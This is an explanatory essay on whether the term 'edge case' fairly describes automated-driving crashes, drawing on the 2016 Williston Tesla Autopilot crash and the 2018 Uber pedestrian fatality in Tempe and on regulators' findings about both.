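# Whether automated driving crashes are really long-tail edge cases

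## What "edge case" means and what the dispute is about

In automated driving, an edge case is a situation described as rare or unusual, most often to explain why a car handled it badly. Engineers in other fields use the term more narrowly, for a problem that appears only at some extreme, such as the largest number a program accepts. The looser use became contentious because companies or their supporters have often applied it to crashes in which cars under computer control hit stopped vehicles, a truck crossing the road, and a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. Critics reply that every road has stopped vehicles, trucks and pedestrians, that the makers knew their systems could not handle them, and that the label moves blame away from the design. Others accept that the objects are common but argue that the combinations are rare and too numerous to collect in advance.

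What a maker has to do depends on which view is right. If cars fail in common scenes, the maker can list those scenes, test the cars on them and keep the cars off the roads where they fail. If cars fail in rare combinations, no list of tests is complete, and assurance (the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe) has to rest on more than a list.

### Who is driving, and how a car comes to brake

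SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automation into levels from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Most of the disputed crashes involve Level 2 or Level 4. A driver-assistance system (Level 2), such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human watches the road and takes over when it errs. A driverless system (Level 4), such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving within set limits, with no human driver responsible. Those limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, light and weather the maker designed the system for.

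Automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision, falls outside SAE's levels of driving automation. SAE leaves it out because it intervenes only for a moment, according to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021). A car may have both emergency braking and a driver-assistance system, so both can fail in the same crash if the driver-assistance system holds its speed and the emergency braking does not activate.

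An automated car travelling at 110 km/h on a motorway at night has to complete several steps to avoid a car standing in its lane. Cameras, radar and, in some vehicles, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) must detect something ahead. Perception software turns the signals into an object with a position, a speed and a class, such as car, pedestrian or road sign. Tracking software links the detections over time, and prediction software estimates where the object will be in a few seconds, which for a standing car is the same place. Planning software then computes a path and a speed, and control software works the brakes. There is little time for this, because the car covers about 30 metres a second and needs nearly 80 metres to stop with firm braking, at 6 metres per second squared. If it starts braking only 50 metres away, it hits the standing car at about 65 km/h.

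An error early in this chain need not end in a crash. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a camera system that loses the vehicle in front for one frame because of glare, an error that the tracking software will very likely correct. In ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, the glare is a triggering condition, and the weakness it exposes is a functional insufficiency, meaning an incomplete specification or an inadequate implementation. Harm follows when the later stages don't correct the error and the car has no margin left, for instance because it is close behind another vehicle at speed. With a driver-assistance system, the driver is another safeguard, so a crash usually requires a lapse by the driver too.

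Making a car brake more readily reduces missed detections but increases false braking, which means braking for an object that is not a threat. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) explains that one missed hazard can be fatal, while too many false alarms make a car over-cautious. Prediction has the same problem, since software that overestimates how often other people behave dangerously drives too timidly, and software that underestimates it fails without warning. Engineers have to choose a threshold, so when a car does not brake, the reason may be a deliberate trade-off as well as a gap in what the software has learned.

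Some newer designs replace most of the chain with a single learned model that turns sensor data into driving actions. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *WOD-E2E* that the older, modular designs are easier to interpret and debug. With a single model, an investigator may find it harder to tell which step failed.

### Three ways of being rare

Whether an event is rare depends on the denominator. People in this dispute count how often an event occurs per mile driven, among crashes, or in the training data, the recorded examples used to train a system's perception or driving software.

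Xu and colleagues at Waymo searched logs covering 6,391,012 miles for difficult scenes. Automatic filters kept 6,888 of those miles, about 0.1 percent, and human reviewers accepted roughly 30 percent of these, which left 0.03 percent of the total. Most of the categories in the resulting dataset are ordinary, such as construction zones, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles cutting in. Others cover debris and special vehicles. Pedestrians are common, but encounters with them that the reviewers judged hard are rare. Even at 0.03 percent, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover three or four such miles.

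Counting by the mile also makes every fatal crash a rare event. Liu and Feng put the average distance between fatalities for human drivers at about 100 million miles. Even a fatal crash in which a drunk driver runs a red light is rare by that measure, and nobody thinks its rarity excuses the driver.

How often a situation appears in crashes depends as much on the driving system as on how often the situation occurs on the road. If a car can handle everything except stationary vehicles, its crashes will all involve stationary vehicles, even if it rarely meets one.

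How rare a scene is in the training data depends on where and when the recording car was driven. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of long-tail scenes. For some categories, it counts a scene as long-tail if it falls outside the most frequent 80 percent in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset from Boston and Singapore. About 88 percent of nuScenes is daytime driving, so night scenes qualified. The top speed in nuScenes is about 60 km/h, so overtaking and changing lanes above 100 km/h also qualified, although these manoeuvres and night driving are routine on motorways.

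The car standing in a motorway lane at night shows how much the three counts can differ. Suppose, for illustration, that a car encounters one every 50,000 miles. An ordinary driver might go four years without seeing one, while a fleet that covers a million miles a day would encounter twenty daily. Among crashes, it could be one of the most common types if the system tends not to brake for standing vehicles. A dataset with the speed range of nuScenes would contain no example at motorway speed, however common standing cars were on motorways.

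The rarer a case is in the training data, the more training a network needs to learn it, and the need rises disproportionately, according to two executives of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving technology. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) model a network that trains on one example at a time for *T* steps, where inputs have *d* dimensions and a rare case appears with probability *p*. The useful signal about the rare case grows in proportion to *pT*. The common examples, for which more than one answer is correct, push the network in random directions, and that noise grows as √(*T*/*d*). The ratio of signal to noise is then *p*√(*Td*), so keeping it above a fixed level requires *T* to grow as 1/(*dp*²). A case ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much training. The exact exponent deserves less weight than the direction,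 because they proved the result for a deliberately simple network and Mobileye has built tools to get round the problem. Also, *p* is the case's frequency in the training data, not on the road, so a maker can raise it by choosing what to record.

### Edge case, corner case, long tail

The research literature has no agreed definition of an edge case. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) surveys the literature and finds that "edge case" and related terms are used inconsistently. One proposal it reports separates edge cases from corner cases. In an edge case, a single condition reaches an extreme, such as exceptionally low visibility. In a corner case, several normal conditions coincide, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and a driver ahead who brakes suddenly. Most defenders of the "edge case" label have these rare combinations in mind,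 although many writers use the two terms interchangeably. A situation can also count as an edge case because it is new, as electric scooters were before they became common on the streets.

The long tail, or heavy tail, is a very large number of individually rare situations whose combined probability is too high to ignore. The name comes from the shape of the frequency graph, where a few common situations form a peak and the rest trail off to the right. Liu and Feng complained that people often discussed the "long-tail challenge" without defining it.

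Rahmani and colleagues also quote an older definition by Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, and his co-authors. They define an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. By "rare" they mean that the design process has missed the situation, although it will come up often enough in a full-scale fleet to be a problem. Koopman's 2026 *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* drops the requirement of rarity on the road and counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, even if it is "objectively common". His team had once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, which is common in rainwear, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

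Koopman's main example of a rare combination uses a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any decent training set contains. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is just resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole up, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The objects are the same in both scenes, so the car has to tell the scenes apart mainly by whether the pole is fixed. The person's clothing and any roadworks can also help, though the roadworks may be out of sight round a bend.

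Koopman objects that companies' publicity departments too often treat "edge case" as a "deflection excuse" for an embarrassing story, as though a rare event did not matter for safety. In his view, safety work begins with edge cases, which call for both a response on the road and a correction by the engineers.

Koopman's definition helps an engineer decide what to record next, but it is much weaker as an explanation of a crash. He holds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle is by definition an edge case, so calling a crash an edge case only repeats that the car made a mistake. The term covers very different causes. Perhaps nobody recorded night driving, or the maker had the recordings and the retraining did not work, a possibility Koopman himself raises about school buses. Or an engineer might have set a braking threshold high to avoid false braking, which has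 little to do with training. Koopman writes that whether a company should have dealt with a gap earlier is a legitimate concern, but separate from whether the gap was an edge case. That is consistent, but it doesn't settle who is responsible. The definition becomes informative only when someone measures the gaps in the training data before a crash, instead of inferring them from the crash.

Koopman's definition also departs from ordinary usage. Tech Brew wrote in 2026 that many robotaxi mishaps, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses, are not edge cases because they are relatively common, but they do count under Koopman's definition.

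### Common scenes or rare combinations

The US road-safety regulator, which investigates defects and oversees recalls, made the bluntest official statement of the critics' view. NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems on 8 July about cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote, "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", and called the inability to handle them a functional insufficiency. Koopman takes the same view of particular failures, whatever he calls them. *The Waymo School Bus Problem* ranks driving past a school bus while children get on or off among the most clear-cut violations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew many of his edge cases from the streets around his home in Cambridge, Massachusetts,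 where one stopped truck can block a narrow one-way road.

There is a strong argument for this view. Flares and cones are meant to be noticed, and learner drivers have to cope with them. A manufacturer can therefore list such scenes before any car goes on sale, stage them on a test track, and narrow the operating limits if the car fails. Because common scenes recur, failures in them will too. If the manufacturer already knew of the weakness, the crash was foreseeable even if details such as the angle of the sun or the colour of the trailer were unusual, because every crash has unusual details.

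Those who stress rare combinations can accept NHTSA's sentence and still dispute the conclusion. They would say that emergency scenes are common as a category, but no two are alike. The arithmetic supports this. If five independent conditions each hold on one mile in a hundred, all five hold together on one mile in ten billion, and a fleet driving a billion miles a year would meet that combination about once a decade. There are vast numbers of such combinations. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect them all is like a game of Pokémon and "doesn't work very well", because new situations keep arriving. He contrasted the cars with a sixteen-year-old just out of driving lessons, who has seen very little but can reason about the rest.

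*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives another reason why such failures stay hidden. Its example is a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road facing oncoming traffic. Suppose a system gets this scene wrong every time. Training minimises average error, and a scene of probability *p* adds only about *p* to that average, so training does almost nothing to correct the failure, and the overall failure rate may still look acceptable. Scenes like this make up most of the risk when added together, even though the risk from each one is negligible.

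Some critics of the industry also hold this view. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies, discussed a driverless car stuck in wet concrete and concluded that however much data the companies train on, "there's always something new". Koopman agrees that nobody will catch every edge case, so he wants companies to take remote assistants (people who advise or direct a driverless car from a distance) far more seriously.

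Mobileye's own account weakens the claim that the long tail can't be listed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the tail huge but "enumerable" with the right tools, and their examples include double parking and pedestrians spilling out of a bus, neither of which would surprise a city driver. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) instead separates "black swan" events, which are essentially unrepeatable, from reproducible failures, such as a recurring weakness with partly hidden pedestrians. The company pursues only the reproducible failures. Much of the disagreement is about how many real crashes fall into each category, and only examining the crashes can settle it.

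### Four questions to put to a crash

To say whether a scene was common, one has to state the denominator and describe the scene at a sensible level of detail. Too much detail makes every crash unique, while a description as broad as "a car did not stop" makes them all the same.

A limitation is known if the maker or supplier knew before the crash that the system was not built to handle something. Evidence can come from owner's manuals, suppliers' statements, test results and reports by the NTSB, the US board that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, described edge cases to Tech Brew as "the unknowns". A weakness printed in the maker's own manual hardly fits that description, even if the scene that exposes it is rare.

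If the same failure has happened before, that is strong evidence against calling the crash an unrepeatable accident, but "the same" has to be defined. One workable test, from Mobileye, is to name the type of scene, gather many variations of it, and see whether the system does markedly worse on them than on average. Outsiders seldom have access to the software, so they must compare crash reports, which is a cruder method. An earlier crash also bears on what the maker knew, because it put the limitation on record.

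Blame for a crash can fall on the driver who was not watching, the pedestrian, another motorist, or the car's designers. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the engineer Missy Cummings warned regulators that car companies tend to excuse the technology's bad behaviour and blame humans for misusing it. Humans did sometimes misuse it, but a driver can be at fault for looking away while the maker is also at fault for a system that let him. A finding against the driver does not settle whether the car should have braked.

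## A truck crossing the road: Williston, Florida, 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of an oncoming truck that was turning left across its path towards a side road. The Tesla's driver died. He had been heading east at 74 mph (119 km/h) on US-27A, a four-lane road with a grass median, a 65 mph limit, and ordinary junctions and driveways. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot did not slow the car, the collision warning did not sound, and the automatic emergency braking did not activate. The driver did not brake or steer either. Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and in that time the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The Florida Highway Patrol cited the truck driver for failing to yield.

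NHTSA's crash investigators concluded that the driver had at least seven seconds to start avoiding the truck. They took a similar car and truck to the site, as Herrera described in *Special Crash Investigations Program* (2018), and found that someone at a driver's eye height could see the top of the truck from 432 metres away and all of it from 293 metres.

The car struck the truck about 14 metres behind its front end. At 10 to 15 mph, a plausible speed for a loaded truck pulling away, the truck would have taken two or three seconds to move that far across the car's path. A braking system that reacts only to objects in its own lane would have had about that long to respond. An attentive driver would have had longer, because they could also have reacted when the truck was starting to turn.

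### What Tesla and Mobileye said

Tesla published its account on 30 June 2016, and Traffic Technology Today and WRAL TechWire both reprinted it. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. It used the words "extremely rare circumstances" to describe the impact, in which the car went under the trailer and the windscreen took the blow instead of the parts of the car built to absorb one. Tesla did not call a truck crossing a road rare, but others did. Robohub's *Man dies while driven by Tesla Autopilot* (2016) called a truck crossing a highway at right angles "an unusual situation" and guessed that something might have gone wrong for it to happen, but the truck was making a left turn at a junction.

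Mobileye, which supplied the camera system, gave a different explanation, in which the colour of the trailer hardly mattered. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot's automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye's system* quotes Mobileye's communications chief, Dan Galves, as saying that the industry defined emergency braking as a way to avoid rear-end collisions and that current systems were not designed to act on a vehicle crossing from the side. Mobileye would add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path from 2018.

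Tesla replied that Autopilot was its own design and did not depend on Mobileye's definition. It said that since January 2016 the car had braked for anything that interrupted the view of the road surface ahead, provided the radar also indicated an obstacle. At Williston, the high white trailer had returned a radar signal much like that of an overhead sign, so the car did not brake.

The two accounts lead to different conclusions about how rare such a failure is. If Tesla was right, the car could brake for a crossing truck but failed to because of an unlucky combination of the truck's height, colour and radar echo. Mobileye's account implies that the car would have failed to brake for almost any crossing vehicle. The NTSB's description of the system partly supports Tesla's account, because the car could in principle brake for an object it had failed to classify if both camera and radar detected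 it. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness reported no trouble with glare, but this doesn't rule out Tesla's account, because the poor contrast Tesla described doesn't require glare.

The comparison with an overhead sign also suggests the failure was less specific to that afternoon than it first sounds. Radar measures how fast an object approaches or recedes. A truck crossing at right angles is moving neither toward the car nor away from it, so the gap closes at the car's own speed, as it would with a sign, a bridge or a parked car. A car that braked for every such echo would often brake for signs, so engineers programmed the software to discount many of them. Overhead signs and tall trailers are both common on highways, and software designed to ignore the signs may ignore the trailers too.

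### The crossing-path tests of 2011

In an NHTSA-sponsored project five years before the crash, carmakers and suppliers tried to find out whether automatic braking could deal with crossing vehicles. *Objective Tests for Automatic Crash Imminent Braking (CIB) Systems* (Carpenter, Feldmann and colleagues, 2011) reported the results. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Continental and Delphi took part, but Tesla and Mobileye did not.

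They first ranked crashes by harm. Among collisions between vehicles, left turns across oncoming traffic came third and straight crossings fourth. In one national sample, limited to newer cars with frontal damage, straight crossings alone accounted for 17.5 percent of the harm, measured in functional years lost to injury. Collisions with a vehicle crossing another's path were therefore a common type of serious crash, regardless of Robohub's view of trucks on highways.

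The team then towed an inflatable car across the path of test vehicles. Three vehicles with braking systems typical of the time did not brake for the straight crossing. One gave a warning, but only because the target had entered the junction too early. The team's own prototypes did no better at first. In the final round, the one prototype they tested with radar and a single camera braked in 4 of 31 runs, and it barely slowed. All 4 were at the lowest combination of speeds, 20 mph for the car and 10 mph for the target. In the left-turn test, none of the vehicles braked in any run, including 7 runs with the first three vehicles and 32 with the prototypes.

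An experimental two-camera system, which judged distance by comparing the two views, did better, tracking the crossing target in 14 of 15 runs. In 8 of them, it would have triggered braking a full second before impact. So a system could detect a crossing vehicle in 2011, but unreliably and late. Firm braking that took effect one second before impact would have slowed the Williston car only from 74 mph to about 50.

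Carpenter and colleagues excluded crossing vehicles from the project for two main reasons. They said the events leading up to these crashes are hard to predict, and that a system sensitive enough to catch them may brake falsely. In six weeks of ordinary driving, the prototypes had already activated falsely at roadside objects, in curves and under overhead structures.

### Why NHTSA found no defect

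NHTSA opened investigation PE16-007 on 28 June 2016 to examine emergency braking and Autopilot in 43,781 Teslas, and closed it in January 2017. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) examines whether the industry had progressed since the 2011 tests. Investigators surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several major suppliers. None said it had designed its emergency braking to respond to crossing vehicles in any model up to the 2016 model year.

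Both sensors in Tesla's system fitted this pattern. The camera's chip, a Mobileye EyeQ3, recognised vehicles using a large dataset of images of their rears, in which the side of a trailer was not a valid target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. The car braked only if both sensors detected a target, which reduced false braking but meant that the car would not brake if either one missed. In terms of the three counts, the side of a trailer was rare in the training data because the designers had a different job in mind, so its rarity there isn't evidence of how often drivers see one.

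NHTSA also ran track tests shortly after the crash, with a Model S and a comparable Mercedes. Both cars avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic artificial target in the straight-crossing or left-turn tests. This is the best evidence against Tesla's explanation, because the Model S failed without a high trailer that could be mistaken for a road sign. It suggests that a lower or darker trailer would not have saved the driver, but it isn't conclusive, since an artificial target may reflect radar differently from a truck and NHTSA did not publish the number of runs.

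NHTSA concluded that there was no defect. The emergency braking had worked as intended and was in line with the state of the art. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system that required the driver's full attention, and Tesla had told drivers so in the manual, in a user agreement and on the dashboard each time they switched it on. NHTSA listed crossing collisions among the situations "known to be outside" what such systems could handle. It cleared Tesla partly because this limitation was already known, and it did not rely on the crash being rare.

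Under a 1975 court ruling involving General Motors, owners' misuse can count towards a defect if the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen it. NHTSA described distraction lasting more than seven seconds as "uncommon, but foreseeable", so it ordered Tesla to explain what misuse its engineers had considered. The engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or became incapacitated, and NHTSA accepted that the warnings they had built in dealt with the unreasonable part of the risk. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed, and it returned to the subject in a later investigation of Autopilot.

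### The same facts as a known limitation

Critics could accept almost all of NHTSA's technical findings and still draw the opposite conclusion. Crowe (2016) took Mobileye's explanation as an admission in *Autopilot Never Designed to Avoid Scenario of Fatal Accident*, published a day after Tesla's statement. He wrote that if Autopilot could not see vehicles crossing in front of it, "there's no way it's ready for the roads." When NHTSA closed the case, Consumer Watchdog, a California campaign group, complained that the agency had blamed the human instead of the technology and Tesla's marketing.

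This was a known limitation by any ordinary standard. The industry had measured it in 2011, and the camera's supplier already had a date for a remedy. It is less clear whether Tesla knew, because its reply to Mobileye implies that it thought its newer software could brake for a crossing truck. If so, Tesla was mistaken, and it could have found out with a track test, for which NHTSA's investigators needed only a car and a dummy target.

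Drivers had less chance of knowing that the system might miss a crossing truck. BMW's manual stated that its cruise control did not slow for cross traffic. NHTSA noted that Tesla's manual described a handful of situations in which the car might miss a vehicle, then warned broadly that there were many others. NHTSA acknowledged that this was "perhaps not as specific as it could be". Its spokesman, Bryan Thomas, said in a news report carried by Consumer Watchdog that putting a warning in the manual was not enough. Such a general warning protects the maker better than it informs the driver, who still doesn't know to watch for a truck across the road.

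*Fatal Tesla Crash Suggests Autopilot 'Blind Spot'* (Morris, 2016) makes a weaker criticism. It compares Williston with a low-speed crash in Utah, where an unoccupied Model S pulled forward into the overhanging end of a trailer. It relays a suggestion that the car could not detect things above the height of its nose, and notes that trucks make up as much as a quarter of traffic on congested highways. The Utah crash does suggest that height was a problem. But the traffic figure is the wrong measure of how often a car meets a truck side-on, because nearly all of those trucks are going the same way as the car. The car approaches them from behind, which is the view the system was built to recognise.

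NHTSA's supporters have a sound argument that a known limitation in emergency braking need not be a defect. Every car on sale had the same limitation, and a car that brakes for the vehicle ahead but not for crossing traffic is still safer than one with no automatic braking. A rule against selling it would have led to more deaths. The argument does not apply to Autopilot, because a driver with less to do tends to watch less, which makes a gap in what the system can detect matter more.

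### Where the driver could switch it on

The NTSB agreed in September 2017 that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". It attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention and over-reliance on automation. Unlike NHTSA, it also faulted Autopilot's design, which it said contributed to the crash by letting the car driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla's own guidance ruled out.

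According to that guidance in Tesla's manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for highways and limited-access roads, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps. Such roads have no crossing traffic, but US-27A has plenty, and three crashes had happened in the previous five years at the junction where the driver died. The truck was making an ordinary left turn across US-27A, whereas a truck across the lanes of a motorway would be a freak event.

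The car had map data that could tell these roads apart, and it used that data to classify them. On roads without a central divider, it limited the driver to 5 mph above the speed limit. But it classified US-27A as a "preferred roadway" because of the median, and would have allowed up to 90 mph there. Board member Christopher Hart pointed out that the manual was also ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway.

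The NTSB therefore recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards that confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla's update after the crash shortened the time drivers could keep their hands off the wheel, but they could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. NHTSA had written three times that the system did not prevent operation on any type of road, but did not treat this as a defect. NHTSA had to decide whether the product fell short of a legal standard, for which other manufacturers' cars were a fair comparison, whereas the NTSB, which does not assign fault, had to work out how to prevent the next crash.

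### Delray Beach and Warrenton

The next such crash to kill a Tesla driver in Florida happened on 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach. A Model 3 on Autopilot, travelling at 69 mph, hit a truck crossing US 441, and the trailer sheared off the car's roof. Neither the driver nor Autopilot had braked, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board* (2020). The car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel in the eight seconds before the crash, as Levin reported in *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* (2019). The NTSB again blamed the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's over-reliance on automation, and this time it explicitly listed Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. In July 2023 a Tesla driver died near Warrenton, Virginia, after hitting a tractor-trailer on a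 highway. The county sheriff's office said Autopilot had been on.

Someone who favours the rare-combination view can reply that these were three different scenes. Trailers ride at different heights, trucks cross at different angles, and the light varies. These differences are real and affect a camera's image. The Williston crash happened on a bright afternoon, while the Delray Beach crash happened at about 6:17 in the morning, before sunrise. The cars differed too. Tesla had replaced Mobileye's camera system with its own by the time the Model 3 went on sale, so a dataset of vehicle rears on a Mobileye chip can't explain the second crash.

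Yet the differences weaken the original excuse. The later crash happened before dawn, when a white trailer could not have blended into a bright sky. A failure that recurs in different light and with different software is less likely to be caused by the light or the old software, and more likely to be caused by what the crashes share: the side of a trailer across the lane, a road with crossing traffic, and a driver relying on Autopilot. After Williston, Tesla also could not claim that it had never thought of a crossing truck, even if the scene was still rare per mile.

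Three fatal crashes in seven years do not show how often the system failed, because crash reports include the trucks that Autopilot missed but not those it braked for. If later versions stopped for 99 of every 100 crossing trucks, the remaining failures might well depend on some unusual mix of height, angle and light, but that mix would be irrelevant if they stopped for very few. NHTSA's track tests suggest that the 2016 car would have stopped for very few. To find out about later versions, testers could tow trailers of several heights across a test track, by day and before dawn, and count how often the car brakes.

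## A pedestrian outside a crosswalk: Tempe, Arizona, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and software. Uber was developing a driverless (Level 4) system but still put an employee, the safety operator, behind the wheel to take over when the system erred. The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres ahead. Signs on the median directed pedestrians to use it, although the median also had brick paving that looked like a footpath to the road.

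Unlike the Tesla at Williston, this car detected what it was about to hit, 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs those seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No prediction; not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
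| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Nowhere; stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere; stationary | Continued |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere; stationary | Continued |
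| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |
| 0 | | | Hit her at 39 mph |

The car had lost a little speed by then, mostly because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

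### How a label became a predicted path

Uber's software classified an object, assigned it a goal typical of that class, and then combined the goal with the object's past positions to predict its path. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along the lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, which it treated as stationary and ignored unless the object was already in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a person would cross only by using their measured movement, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

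The software could spot people away from crosswalks, but it had no built-in assumption that they would cross. The headline of Beene and Levin (2019), *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018 Wasn't Programmed to Spot Jaywalkers*, is therefore slightly too strong.

The software also stopped using an object's earlier positions to predict its path each time the object's classification changed, which made this worse. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions, so the software had no speed for a newly reclassified object and usually assumed it was standing still. Herzberg had just entered the lane to the car's left 3.9 seconds before impact. That lane was 4.1 metres wide, and at an ordinary walking pace she would cross it in about three seconds and be in front of the car when it arrived. Two positions half a second apart would have shown roughly where she was heading, but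 the software kept discarding the earlier one.

Peter Ladkin, a safety engineer, pointed out on a specialist mailing list that the reset did not allow for a rule that, whatever the object was, it was moving and the car was going to hit it (Ladkin 2019, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*).

The reset cannot fully explain the wrong prediction, though. The classification stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave the software a full second of movement to base its prediction on. It still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane, when Herzberg was walking straight across it. The goal the software assigned to bicycles apparently outweighed her sideways movement. A steadier classification would therefore not have been enough if it had been wrong.

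Early detection did not help because the software did not correctly predict Herzberg's path in time for the car to stop. Uber limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Under those limits, by a rough calculation, the car had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact to stop short of her. The car first detected her more than three seconds before that point.

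Uber's car was checking for obstacles in its path, but Herzberg did not enter that path until the last second and a half, and the software had not predicted that she would. Early commentary had assumed that the sensors missed her. In Scientific American's *Uber Self-Driving Car Fatality Reveals the Technology's Blind Spots*, Ragunathan Rajkumar, a self-driving researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, found the crash puzzling because even with a jaywalker a car "is still always looking for obstacles in its path".

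A later policy paper, *Fast or Accurate?* (2022), says the car's sensors gave conflicting readings until it was too late, when they all indicated a pedestrian. The log does not support this. After the first radar detection, every recorded change of label came from the lidar data, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It also did not need to do so before braking, since a car should avoid hitting a vehicle or a bicycle too.

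### The one-second delay

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the car delayed braking for one second while the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another route, and while the operator had a chance to take over. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car used it. If not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

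Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay to prevent false braking and needless swerving. Ladkin thought there were sound technical reasons for such caution, since a car that brakes hard when a human would not is likely to be hit from behind. Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed false braking.

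The delay probably mattered less than the failed prediction. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had started braking then, within Uber's limits, it would by a rough estimate still have hit her at a little over 30 mph, because the braking would have built up so slowly. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have cut the impact speed to a little over 20 mph. Her chances of surviving would have been far better at that speed, so Uber's caution about braking did matter, but it applied only once the car was already dangerously close to her.

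Less than two months after the crash, Meyer's *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona Pedestrian Crash* (2018) relayed a report that the software had detected Herzberg but decided that "it didn't need to react right away". That describes the last second before impact well, but in the four seconds before that, the software had not predicted a collision, so it was not postponing a reaction.

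### The operator and the disabled brakes

Uber's design relied on the operator in an emergency, yet the car did not alert her when the delay began. Its only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The Tempe police chief at first said there seemed to be little the operator could have done, because Herzberg had walked out "like a flash" (Jenkins, 2018). The police later took the same car back to the site at night, and an officer at the wheel could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

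The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. During the trip, she looked down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She had also completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and people monitor a machine badly when it seldom fails. Uber had reason to expect this, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the year before the crash, even though its supervisors rarely checked the videos from inside the cars. It had also cut the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash.

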